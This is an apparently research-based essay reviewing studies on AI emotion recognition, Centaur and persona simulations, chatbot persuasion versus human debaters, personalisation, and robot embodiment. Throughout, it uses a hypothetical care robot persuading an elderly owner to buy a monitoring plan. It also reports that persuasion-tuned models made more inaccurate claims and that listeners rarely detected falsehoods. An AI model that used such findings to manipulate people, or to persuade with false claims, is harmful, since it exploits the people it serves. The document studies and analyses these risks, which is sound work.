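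The face-reading program was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. It reported disgust or anger in 25 of the 40 conversations, although most people said they had felt happy, calm or attentive. Dragut and colleagues call this a "poker face" effect. People furrowed their brows as they concentrated on talking to the machine, and the program misread this as hostility. A care robot with the same fault might mistake its owner's careful listening for dislike.

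The language model did better, at 45%. But people reported happiness after 14 of the 40 conversations, so a program that always guessed "happy" would have scored 35%. The language model recognised 12 of those 14 cases but only one of eight in which people said they felt attentive. It also confused the emotion in a story with the emotion of the person telling it. For example, it could label someone "afraid" when they were cheerfully describing an old fright.

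With only twenty people and one fairly simple face program, this study can't show how well the best system of late 2026 would do. It also lacked the human comparison needed for a fair judgement. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) had readers and models guess the emotions that writers of social media posts had reported. The readers scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models scored 0.51. If people are this bad at the task too, a robot could match a human salesman without being very accurate.

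### The U1's 90%

The boldest published claim is for UBTech's U1, a companion robot that, Infobae reports, recognises more than 20 emotional states from voice and face with over 90% accuracy. Infobae doesn't say what the states are, who judged which state a person was in, or where the test took place, and the accuracy figure means little without those details.

A program's accuracy score depends partly on which emotional states it has to tell apart, since laughter and sobbing are much easier to distinguish than boredom and calm. It also depends on how common each state is in the test recordings. If 85% of the recordings were of calm people, a program that labelled everyone "calm" would score 85% without recognising any emotion. With 20 equally common states, random guessing would score 5%, so a score of 90% would be remarkable.

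The source of the labels matters even more. The U1's 90% is much more likely to measure agreement with the instructions a company gave its actors than with what ordinary people at home say they feel. GPT-4o got 86% on posed photographs, so 90% agreement with actors' instructions is plausible. Agreeing with 90% of people's own reports would far exceed any of the results above, and would be hard to explain when the observers in El-Tawil and colleagues' study agreed so poorly with the speakers they were rating.

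Machines can also be overconfident about the emotions they read. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini labelled 535 recordings of emotional German speech and rated its own confidence. Its average confidence was 0.82, but only 30.1% of its answers matched the official labels, partly because Gemini chose its own words for the emotions and these didn't always fit the official categories. Even so, a robot with high confidence in a wrong guess may act on it, when a lower confidence score could have prompted it to ask the person first.

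Some early users of the U1 report waiting up to 10 seconds for a reply, and a brief moment of fear could have passed by then. For a convincing test of how well the robot reads emotions, researchers would put it in ordinary homes for a few weeks, ask people at random moments what they were feeling, and compare the robot's guesses with those of a relative in the same room.

### Ten million choices

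Predicting behaviour is easier than reading feelings in one respect, because a choice, such as pressing the left button, can be recorded without anyone having to judge whether it happened. Binz, a researcher at the Helmholtz centre in Munich, and his colleagues used such records to build a model called Centaur, which they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

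Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each experiment in plain English. In one, a participant chooses between two slot machines, sees how many points she has won or lost, and chooses again. They then took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further to predict each choice from everything that came before it. They left the original model unchanged and adjusted only a set of added numbers equal to 0.15% of its size. The training took about five days on a single graphics chip.

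They tested Centaur on participants whose choices it had not seen. The score was the average negative log-likelihood:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, and $N$ is the number of choices. A lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments used for the comparison.

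Centaur also did well on tasks that were not in its training data. After training on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, it predicted choices in a magic-carpet version better than the specialised model did. It still outperformed Llama when an experiment offered three slot machines instead of two, and on logical reasoning questions, a subject not covered in its training data. In another test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35%. Human observers had shown the same difference. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this meant Centaur had picked up something important about human thought.

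Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who took no part in the work, called the model "pretty impressive" in the same article. Other cognitive scientists doubted that it thinks anything like a person. Science (2025) reported that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. These are serious faults in a theory of the mind, which should account for human limits such as forgetting. They matter less for a robot that only needs to predict which button someone will press.

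A second criticism comes from a later study, which suggests that Centaur was very good at memorising patterns and did not necessarily simulate thought, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Suppose most people in an experiment repeat whichever choice last won them points. A model could learn that habit and predict well without understanding the instructions, then fail when the instructions changed. Centaur's results on the magic carpet and third slot machine tasks are some evidence against pure memorisation, but both tasks closely resemble ones in the training data. A robot might have to predict behaviour in very different situations, such as an old woman deciding whether to pay for night-time monitoring.

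A third objection is that prediction alone explains nothing. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the collection of experiments as a resource but disputes the claim that the model contributes to a unified theory of cognition. This is mainly a dispute about science. A salesman doesn't need a theory of the mind to sell, although one can help with a kind of customer he has never met.

Centaur also predicts choices in which people have very little at stake. Participants in its data played for points or small sums, usually in a single session, and the data contain little about their ages, personalities or circumstances. The model can use a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, but it was not built to use information from one part of a person's life to predict their behaviour in another.

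### Simulating one particular person

Some researchers have tried to supply that missing knowledge. In 2024 Joon Sung Park of Stanford and his colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person would. People don't answer such questions in exactly the same way twice, so the researchers asked the participants again two weeks later and compared the simulations with that standard:

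$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{how often the simulation matches the person}}{\text{how often the person matches herself}}$$

On a large social survey, the simulations matched people's answers about 69% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The simulations were therefore about 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. This is a strong result for two hours of conversation, and a household robot would hear far more than that. But the survey mostly covered attitudes and habits that people can describe in an interview, not what they would do when tired, frightened or under pressure from a salesman.

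Predicting how someone will respond to an argument seems harder. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) used discussions from Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The researchers built a profile of each poster from their writing style and the topics they read about. They then deleted the poster's last message and had a language model write a replacement in character. A second model judged whether the replacement showed a change of mind.

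The test used pairs of discussions, one in which the real person had changed their mind and one in which they hadn't. The simulation ranked 66.9% of the pairs correctly with the profile and 60.5% without it, when chance would be 50%. The profile therefore helped by only about six points, and the simulation still failed to rank about a third of the pairs correctly.

In a smaller test, five people described themselves and debated with a language model, and simulations built from their descriptions debated with the same model. An automatic judge scored how far each was persuaded. The scores for the real and simulated people had a moderate correlation of about 0.45, though with only five people the true figure could be quite different. The average scores matched more closely, at 4.9 out of 9 for the people and 4.8 for the simulations. A company could therefore find such simulations useful for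 estimating how a crowd will respond long before it could rely on them to predict one customer's response.

These profiles contained much less information than a robot could learn in a year, and a better record might produce much better simulations. But people's inconsistency limits how accurate those simulations can be. If an owner would agree to the monitoring plan on some evenings and refuse it on others for reasons she couldn't name, a robot with a perfect record of her past could still only estimate how likely she was to agree.

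### Forecasting a choice and changing it

Suppose the care robot predicts with 95% confidence that its owner will refuse the monitoring plan. Even an excellent forecast could be useless to the manufacturer, which still wouldn't know what would make her accept. She may refuse whatever the robot says. The most predictable choices are often the hardest to change, because people make them out of long habit or firm conviction.

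A forecast estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a choice $y$ given what the machine knows about the person, $x$. To influence her, the robot needs to know how much a particular act $a$ would raise that probability compared with doing nothing:

$$\text{effect of } a = P(y \mid x, \text{do } a) - P(y \mid x, \text{do nothing})$$

The word "do" means that the robot performs the act itself, rather than observing cases where it happened to occur. The difference matters because past records can mislead. Suppose earlier robots told the story about a fall only to owners who had already said no twice. Few of those owners would have bought the plan, so a model trained on the records would predict refusal after the story, even though the story might have persuaded some of them. Similarly, owners whose daughters ring every Sunday might buy the plan more often because worried daughters recommend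 it. In that case, a call about something else would not make a purchase more likely.

Centaur's score and the simulations' survey results measure how accurate forecasts are. The forum test comes a little closer to measuring influence, since it involves predicting whether someone will respond to an argument, but it doesn't compare what the same person would have done after a different argument. Dragut and colleagues tested whether a robot could change how people felt. Its second conversation was meant to make all 20 participants happy, and 12 said afterwards that they were. None had reported happiness before the experiment. But no comparison group had an ordinary chat with the robot, so the participants might have cheered up anyway, perhaps because they had got used to it or were nearly finished.

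The robot had less success with other emotions. In the first conversation it usually tried to evoke an unpleasant or surprising emotion, such as disgust or anger, but people most often felt attentive. Participants also sometimes misread its aim, and four times they thought it was trying to frighten them when it was trying to make them happy.

The reliable way to learn what changes people's choices is to randomly vary what the robots do and compare the results. A company could have a random half of its robots tell owners the story about a fall and the other half explain the price. If 20% of owners buy after hearing the price, each group would need roughly 1,100 owners to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 25% among those who hear the story. A company with a million robots could easily run this test, but a single robot couldn't run it on its one owner, because she decides about the plan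 only a few times and each attempt affects how she responds to the next.

A company could combine the two kinds of knowledge by testing a robot's acts on thousands of owners, then using a behaviour model to work out which of them a new owner resembles. This needs no deep understanding of anyone, and it could work even if the robot often misread the new owner's face. It would work better the more owners differ in what persuades them. If nearly everyone responds best to the same clear information about costs and falls, the robot would gain little from knowing which owners are afraid of the dark.

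## Does AI persuade by knowing the person or by supplying information?

An invented example shows how much a robot could gain from knowing its listeners. Suppose half the customers for the night-time monitoring plan are thrifty and half are frightened. Thrifty customers buy 20% of the time after a pitch about price and 10% of the time after a pitch about falls, and for frightened customers the rates are reversed. A robot that gives everyone the same pitch sells to 15% of them with either pitch, while one that can tell the groups apart and choose the better pitch for each sells to 20%.

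The general formula for the gain is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\max_m \tau_i(m)\big] - \max_m \mathbb{E}_i\big[\tau_i(m)\big]$$

Here $\tau_i(m)$ is the effect of message $m$ on person $i$, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is an average over people. In the first term, each person gets the message that works best on her, and in the second, everyone gets the message that works best on average.

Experiments with chatbots have found that personalising political arguments makes them only slightly more persuasive. The chatbots seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims quickly, which requires little knowledge of the listener. Personalisation has appeared more effective for personal choices, such as picking a holiday, but that evidence is weaker. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that had been interacting with the same person for a year.

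### Champions against chatbots

The best evidence on whether AI persuades by supplying information comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with either a human stranger or one of several leading AI models, without being told which, and then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

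The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 percentage points further than the control conversations did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points, the top performers in an online persuasion tournament by 5.6 and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

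By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven older studies, all available by May 2025, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. But seven of its twelve comparisons used a single written message, and most of those messages came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group. The AI, which had instructions to describe concretely what a donation would achieve, increased them by 21.3 pence. A pound that someone has only just received is easy to give away,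 so the AI's advantage might not carry over to larger gifts.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated their statements again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. Any lasting effect from 14 minutes of typing is surprising, but a two-point shift would change few decisions.

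### The same AI at human speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers tried to reduce these differences by changing the conditions for both the AI and the debaters.

The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. The researchers also tested a version of the AI that wrote replies of roughly the debaters' length and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7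 to +1.6.

This result is some evidence against the view that AI already wins by understanding people. An AI that had worked out what would move a particular listener should be able to say it in 50 words. Yet at human speed, the AI lost its advantage and only matched champions who had practised against it. However, it was following instructions to persuade by supplying information, and an AI instructed to study its listener might have made better use of 50 words.

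The participants' ratings also suggest that information mattered more than rapport. On a 100-point scale, slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their sense that it understood them by about 7.

### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

*Claim density* is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The AI made about 37 at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, average claim density (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness ($R^2 = 0.89$). The fit was equally close among the human groups alone. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

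The $R^2$ of 0.89 describes 13 group averages, which hide most of the differences between individual listeners, so it is less decisive than it looks. Slowing the AI down also changed the length of its messages and the pace of the conversation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. When the researchers put claims and words into the same model, claims predicted persuasion better, which is some evidence that content matters as well as length.

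It isn't clear why making more claims persuades people better. Each claim might add a little, or the number of claims might make the case look strong, which would make it a peripheral cue in the two-route theory of persuasion. Making many claims might also substitute for knowing the person. If a listener cares about only a few of the arguments on a subject, a machine that makes 37 claims will probably include one of them without knowing which ones matter to the listener. This would be harder for a talking robot, since a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud.

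Claims don't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did ($R^2 = 0.75$). Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

### What a profile adds to a political argument

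A year earlier, some of the same researchers had tested personalisation directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had information about the participant. In the simplest form of personalisation, the AI was given the participant's starting opinion and their typed reasons for it. In the others, the researchers used nine further facts, such as age, party, education and trust in AI, to train the model or choose its replies.

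| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive draft (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

These figures come from different sets of models, so the ranking is only rough, but personalisation comes last by a wide margin. It added no more than 1 point under any method. In relative terms, further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions up to 27%.

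Software that chooses among an AI's draft replies is the closest thing so far to a machine that learns persuasion from practice. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn the AI wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted change. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. It added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much. Better prediction or more varied drafts could increase the gain.

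The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the AI less accurate. Telling the newer GPT-4o to persuade with information reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. False claims therefore look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

Models were less persuasive when told to use strategies that depend on understanding the listener than when simply told to be as persuasive as they could. One strategy was *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader first draws out someone's views at length, and the other was *moral reframing*, in which the persuader argues from the listener's own values. Human persuaders in the 2026 experiments said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those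 conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

The figure of 0.43 points, however, measures only what advance information adds to a conversation, which is less than the total value of knowing the person. Even an AI without a profile could read everything the participant typed. Someone who has just explained why she opposes a tax will probably explain it again in her first message, so a profile containing that explanation gives the AI the information only one turn earlier. The same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Part of that gain may come from answering the person's own objections, though a conversation also has room for more claims.

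### When more facts didn't help

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the information account. Its two experiments, with 19,145 people, tested how well seven models persuaded on immigration and the minimum wage, and used the exact instruction that had worked best in 2025. Overall, the instruction made no difference. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-5 raised support for its side by only 11 points with the instruction, compared with 20 without it.

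Chen and colleagues then had another model rate the persuasion strategies in 4,790 of the conversations. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with how much people's views changed. Asking about the person's situation and replying directly to what they had said were both associated with larger changes, as one would expect if knowing the listener helps. Urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative, had the strongest association. But the change in views could easily have led to the urging, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already agrees with it.

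The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in the first experiment and 757 in the second, while participants wrote 68. The chatbots may have made plenty of claims even with the plain instruction, so asking for more added little. Rating the prominence of numbers is also different from counting claims. None of this explains why GPT-5 got so much worse. The safest reading is that supplying information often works very well, but telling a model to do it doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

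### Holidays for extraverts

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) is much more favourable to personalisation. The researchers had early versions of ChatGPT write ads and political appeals for people with particular traits, such as an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". In seven small studies with 1,788 people, the matching message got a significantly better response in 20 of 33 tests. In the last study, 297 people each saw both generic ads and ads written for their most pronounced trait. Those who saw the personalised ad for a weekend in Rome first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who saw a generic ad first. The difference for a pair of trainers was not significant.

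Many of these tests asked people to compare an ad for their own personality with one for the opposite personality. An extravert may like the lively ad better without being more likely to buy the phone. She may also prefer it only because the quiet ad put her off, in which case it may work no better than a good ad aimed at everybody. Matz and colleagues acknowledge both problems. When they showed each person only one version, people still rated the matching message as more effective, but they weren't willing to pay significantly more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* likewise reports that people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their openness to experience, but these ratings don't show whether the ads changed anyone's mind.

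A later study suggests that tailoring a message to personality works more reliably when the message also supplies information. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 advertise smartwatches and flu vaccination to Chinese participants with different personalities. At first, matching the ad to the participant's personality worked for only one of four combinations of trait and topic. The ad for people open to new experiences called the watch a timepiece of art and said little about what it did. When Xu and colleagues made every version mention the same core features, such as health monitoring and mobile payment, the effects of matching became much more consistent. They also found that most people preferred certain framings whatever their personality, such as an outgoing tone for a music festival. A company could mistake this general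 appeal for successful personalisation.

The wrong profile can do harm. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations, and personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than both in each study. This makes accuracy important for a robot that has to guess. If a correct guess adds $g$ points and a wrong one costs $c$, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

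$$\frac{c}{g+c}$$

If tailoring an argument gained 2 points when the robot read the person correctly and lost 3 when it didn't (both figures are invented), the robot would need to be right more than 60% of the time for tailoring to help. The best model in the previous section's video test identified the right emotion 51% of the time. At that accuracy, the robot would do better to give everyone its best general argument.

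### A correction and a dispute

The study most often cited against the sceptics is now weaker evidence than it was. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were given six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when they faced GPT-4 with those facts than when they faced a human without them. The same facts did not detectably make human opponents more persuasive.

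The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that this result came from a calculation error. The estimated advantage is still large, with 49% higher odds, but the confidence interval runs from −3% to +128% and the P value is 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat people, but no longer shows that the personal information was the reason. It was too small to settle the question, with only 150 people facing each version of the AI.

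The instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. Without personal facts about its opponent, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person. Knowing the listener may help an AI more when it has to be brief, which would help explain why profiles added so little in the 2026 experiments, where models had no length limit.

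Two larger studies found no clear benefit from personalizing messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested GPT-4's messages about immigration on 1,862 Americans and its messages about teachers' political views on another 1,819. Generic messages and messages based on the reader's age, religion, income, party and other details both changed opinions by a few points. The experiments could have detected a difference of about 2 points between the two kinds of message, but found none. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts also found no advantage for messages GPT-4 tailored to people's demographic details, even when it had more of those details. They suggest that the best case for a policy may rest on points that appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also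 have misjudged what small groups of Americans believe.

Teeny and Matz objected that one should expect a null result from "simple sociodemographics", unlike the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can get these facts much more easily than personality scores. That is a good answer for a campaign working from a voter file, but it doesn't help much with a household robot, which could learn far more about the person it lives with than any campaign could.

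### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the AI knew | Topic | Comparison | Result for personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | One personality trait or political outlook | Mostly products, also climate and exercise | Often a message for the opposite type | Usually better ratings, mixed effects on willingness to pay |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Political and social debates | The same AI without the facts | Large estimate, not significant |
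| Argyle and colleagues | A longer list of demographic facts | Immigration and schools | A generic message | No clear benefit |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and up to nine other facts | 707 political issues | The same AI without the information | 0.43 points |

Differences in what the studies compare probably explain much of their disagreement. A personalised message can more easily beat one written for the wrong kind of person than a good message written for everybody, and it can more easily earn a high rating than change an opinion. The results that favour personalisation mostly come from these easier tests.

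How much personalisation helps probably also depends on the topic. People who disagree about the minimum wage are arguing about the same policy, so evidence about jobs or prices is relevant to all of them. A weekend in Rome can mean nightclubs for one buyer and quiet churches for another. An ad that picks the right version gives the reader a real reason to go, so it works as much by supplying information as by using psychology. A pair of trainers offers fewer such options, and personalising the ads for them had less effect. No experiment compared policies with personal choices under otherwise equal conditions, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

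The monitoring plan is more like the weekend in Rome, because whether it is worth buying depends on the owner's savings, how steady she is on her feet and how she sleeps. An honest adviser would need to know all three, so a robot that knows her well could be more persuasive just by giving more relevant advice.

### How quickly a robot could learn what works on one person

A robot could also ignore personality theories and find out by trial and error what works on its owner. Suppose a robot is meant to get its owner to walk around more often. She gets up 15% of the time when it mentions her garden and 8% of the time when it mentions her doctor. The robot isn't given these rates, so it has to try both appeals to find out which works better.

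Scientists usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of tries of each appeal is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.15 \times 0.85 + 0.08 \times 0.92\big]}{(0.15 - 0.08)^2} \approx 320$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The robot needs about 640 tries, or 64 days at ten a day. In practice it could take longer, because someone who hears ten appeals a day for two months may stop listening, and her health or mood may change before the test ends.

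To sell something, a robot wouldn't need as much certainty as a scientist would. After trying each appeal 50 times over ten days, it could choose whichever had done better and be right about 86% of the time. It could correct a wrong choice later.

Pooling data across robots would make this much faster. A thousand robots, each making ten tries a day, would need only about 6% of their first day's tries to collect 640 results. But the company would still have to work out which other owners she resembled. The draft-picking software in the 2025 experiments relied on this kind of pooling, and adding personal information made little difference.

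Visible reactions could help the robot learn about her in particular, because a smile or a sigh can give it more information than a yes or a no. Suppose the robot scores each reaction, and the average scores for the two appeals differ by half a standard deviation. If it reads her reactions perfectly, it would need only about 63 tries of each appeal, or 13 days. If its scores correlate at only 0.5 with her real reactions, the measured difference shrinks by half and the number of tries quadruples to about 250 of each, which takes 50 days. Poor emotion recognition would therefore cancel most of the advantage.

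Even if a robot read its owner's emotions perfectly, it might be measuring the wrong thing, because she could smile at the mention of her garden and stay in her chair. A robot that learned only from her smiles might become very good at making her smile without getting her to act. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the emotional language or apparent personality of chatbots asking for charitable donations. The changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but had no consistent effect on whether they gave.

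### What a deeper model might add

In experiments on political arguments in text, psychological knowledge of the listener has so far added little detectable persuasion. Models with no length limit gained less than a point from a profile of the listener, and an AI limited to human speed did no better than well-prepared people. These results are evidence against the idea that current chatbots win arguments by understanding the listener's psychology. But a demographic profile is a poor guide to what persuades one person, so the results don't rule out a larger gain for a machine with much better knowledge.

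The thrifty and frightened customers show how poor. Suppose the robot knows only that a customer is a retired woman of 82 with a modest pension, and that 55% of such women are thrifty and 45% are frightened. It talks to all of them about the price and sells to

$$0.55 \times 20\% + 0.45 \times 10\% = 15.5\%$$

That is half a point more than it would sell with no profile, while perfect knowledge would add five points. Researchers who tested only the profile would find only that half-point gain and might conclude that people are much the same. But a small gain from demographics could mean either that people hardly differ in what persuades them or that they differ a great deal in ways their age and party don't reveal.

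But nobody has shown that the other four and a half points exist outside the example. Hackenburg and colleagues went beyond demographics by giving their models people's own reasons for their opinions, and still found little effect. Argyle and colleagues leave open the possibility that hard-to-obtain information or repeated contact would have more effect. A household robot would have both. It could know which of its past suggestions its owner took, whose advice she follows and what she regrets buying.

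One experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would have an AI advise three groups of people on a new decision. In the first group, the AI would have a year's record of each person's real decisions. In the second it would have a stranger's record, and in the third it would have no record but the same freedom to supply information. If the true record added only half a point even for personal choices, the case that AI persuades through deep psychological knowledge would be weak. A gain of five points or more would mean that the profiles in today's studies had missed most of what there was to know about a person.

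## Does a physical body add to an AI's influence?

The chatbots that beat champion debaters had no face, voice or body. A care robot would make its case at home, and its owner would have to refuse it in person. In some experiments, people did more of what a robot asked when it was in the room than when it was on a screen, although the requests were mostly small. It is less clear that a body makes an argument more convincing. Large experiments with human speakers suggest that a face and a sympathetic manner change few opinions, and most robot experiments are too small to detect an effect that small.

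### Two reviews with different answers

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with characters on a screen. Robots in the room were more persuasive than either the same robots on live video or animated characters, and people viewed them more positively. People responded similarly to robots on video and animated characters. Li concluded that being in the room matters more than having a body. On this view, a care robot on a video call would have about as much influence as a cartoon nurse on a tablet, and less than it would have at the bedside. Li recorded the direction of each result but did not pool the effect sizes, so the survey gives no estimate of how much more persuasive the robots were.

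Ten years later, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues did pool the effect sizes, in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (2025). They found 34 usable studies that had tested similar robots both in the room and on a screen or in virtual reality. They compared how human-like people found the robot, how engaged people were, and the robot's *social presence*, the sense of being with another social being rather than using a device. None of the three differed significantly between physical and virtual robots.

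This doesn't contradict Li's finding on persuasion, because Esterwood and colleagues didn't analyse persuasion. Someone may find a robot in her kitchen no more lifelike than one on her tablet, but still find the one in her kitchen harder to refuse. The estimates are also imprecise, since each of the three analyses used only nine to eleven studies. For social presence, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.41 to 0.16, which includes both zero and a fairly strong effect. Results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so a body may matter in some situations and not in others. The participants' average age was about 30, and an 82-year-old might respond differently.

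A related analysis, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, covered 30 studies, with 1,944 people in total, of whether people accepted a robot, which included trusting it and intending to use it. Physical robots again had no significant advantage. The average correlation was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16, which makes a large general effect on acceptance unlikely.

A physical body's effect on what people do may differ from its effect on what they report. Esterwood and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2023), in which physical robots did better on behaviour that researchers observed but not on people's own ratings. Esterwood and colleagues could check this in five studies of engagement, which used measures such as gaze and time spent with the robot. They found no such advantage, though again with a wide margin of error. If Roesler and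 colleagues are right, a questionnaire could easily miss the influence that matters most to a company selling a monitoring plan, which is the robot's effect on whether the owner signs up.

### Requests made in person

In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) had participants move books with the help of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. Participants greeted the robot and cooperated readily in both cases, but when it was physically present they were more likely to carry out an unusual request and kept a greater distance from it. These differences remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to make the robot's gestures clearer, in case people had misread them on a flat screen.

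A robot's movements seem to help too. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* summarises experiments in which robots were more persuasive when they stood closer to people, looked at them and gestured. It also reports that many passers-by ignored a robot that told them off for looking at their phones while walking. Unlike these passers-by, laboratory volunteers have agreed to spend time with a robot. A care robot's owner is probably somewhere in between, since she may be fond of the robot but still want to do other things.

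*A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (2022) examined 60 studies and found similarly mixed results. The setting and the way a robot communicates and interacts had fairly consistent effects. Its social character and persuasive strategy had less consistent effects, so a designer can't assume that a particular personality or sales technique will work.

A bigger body doesn't necessarily make a robot more persuasive. In *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024), a study of 73 people, the small humanoid Nao was more persuasive than Pepper, which is about twice its height, and one robot was more persuasive than a group. The two models differ in more than height, so the result doesn't show that small robots are more persuasive in general, but it counts against the idea that robots persuade by being imposing.

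Looking human can even make a robot less persuasive when it is trying to sell something. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* reports five experiments on salesclerks, in which human-like robots seemed less sincere. The paper explains this through persuasion knowledge, the marketing term for people's understanding of how sellers try to influence them. A robot with a face and a sales pitch may remind customers of human salespeople and lead them to question its motives, which they have no reason to do with a vending machine.

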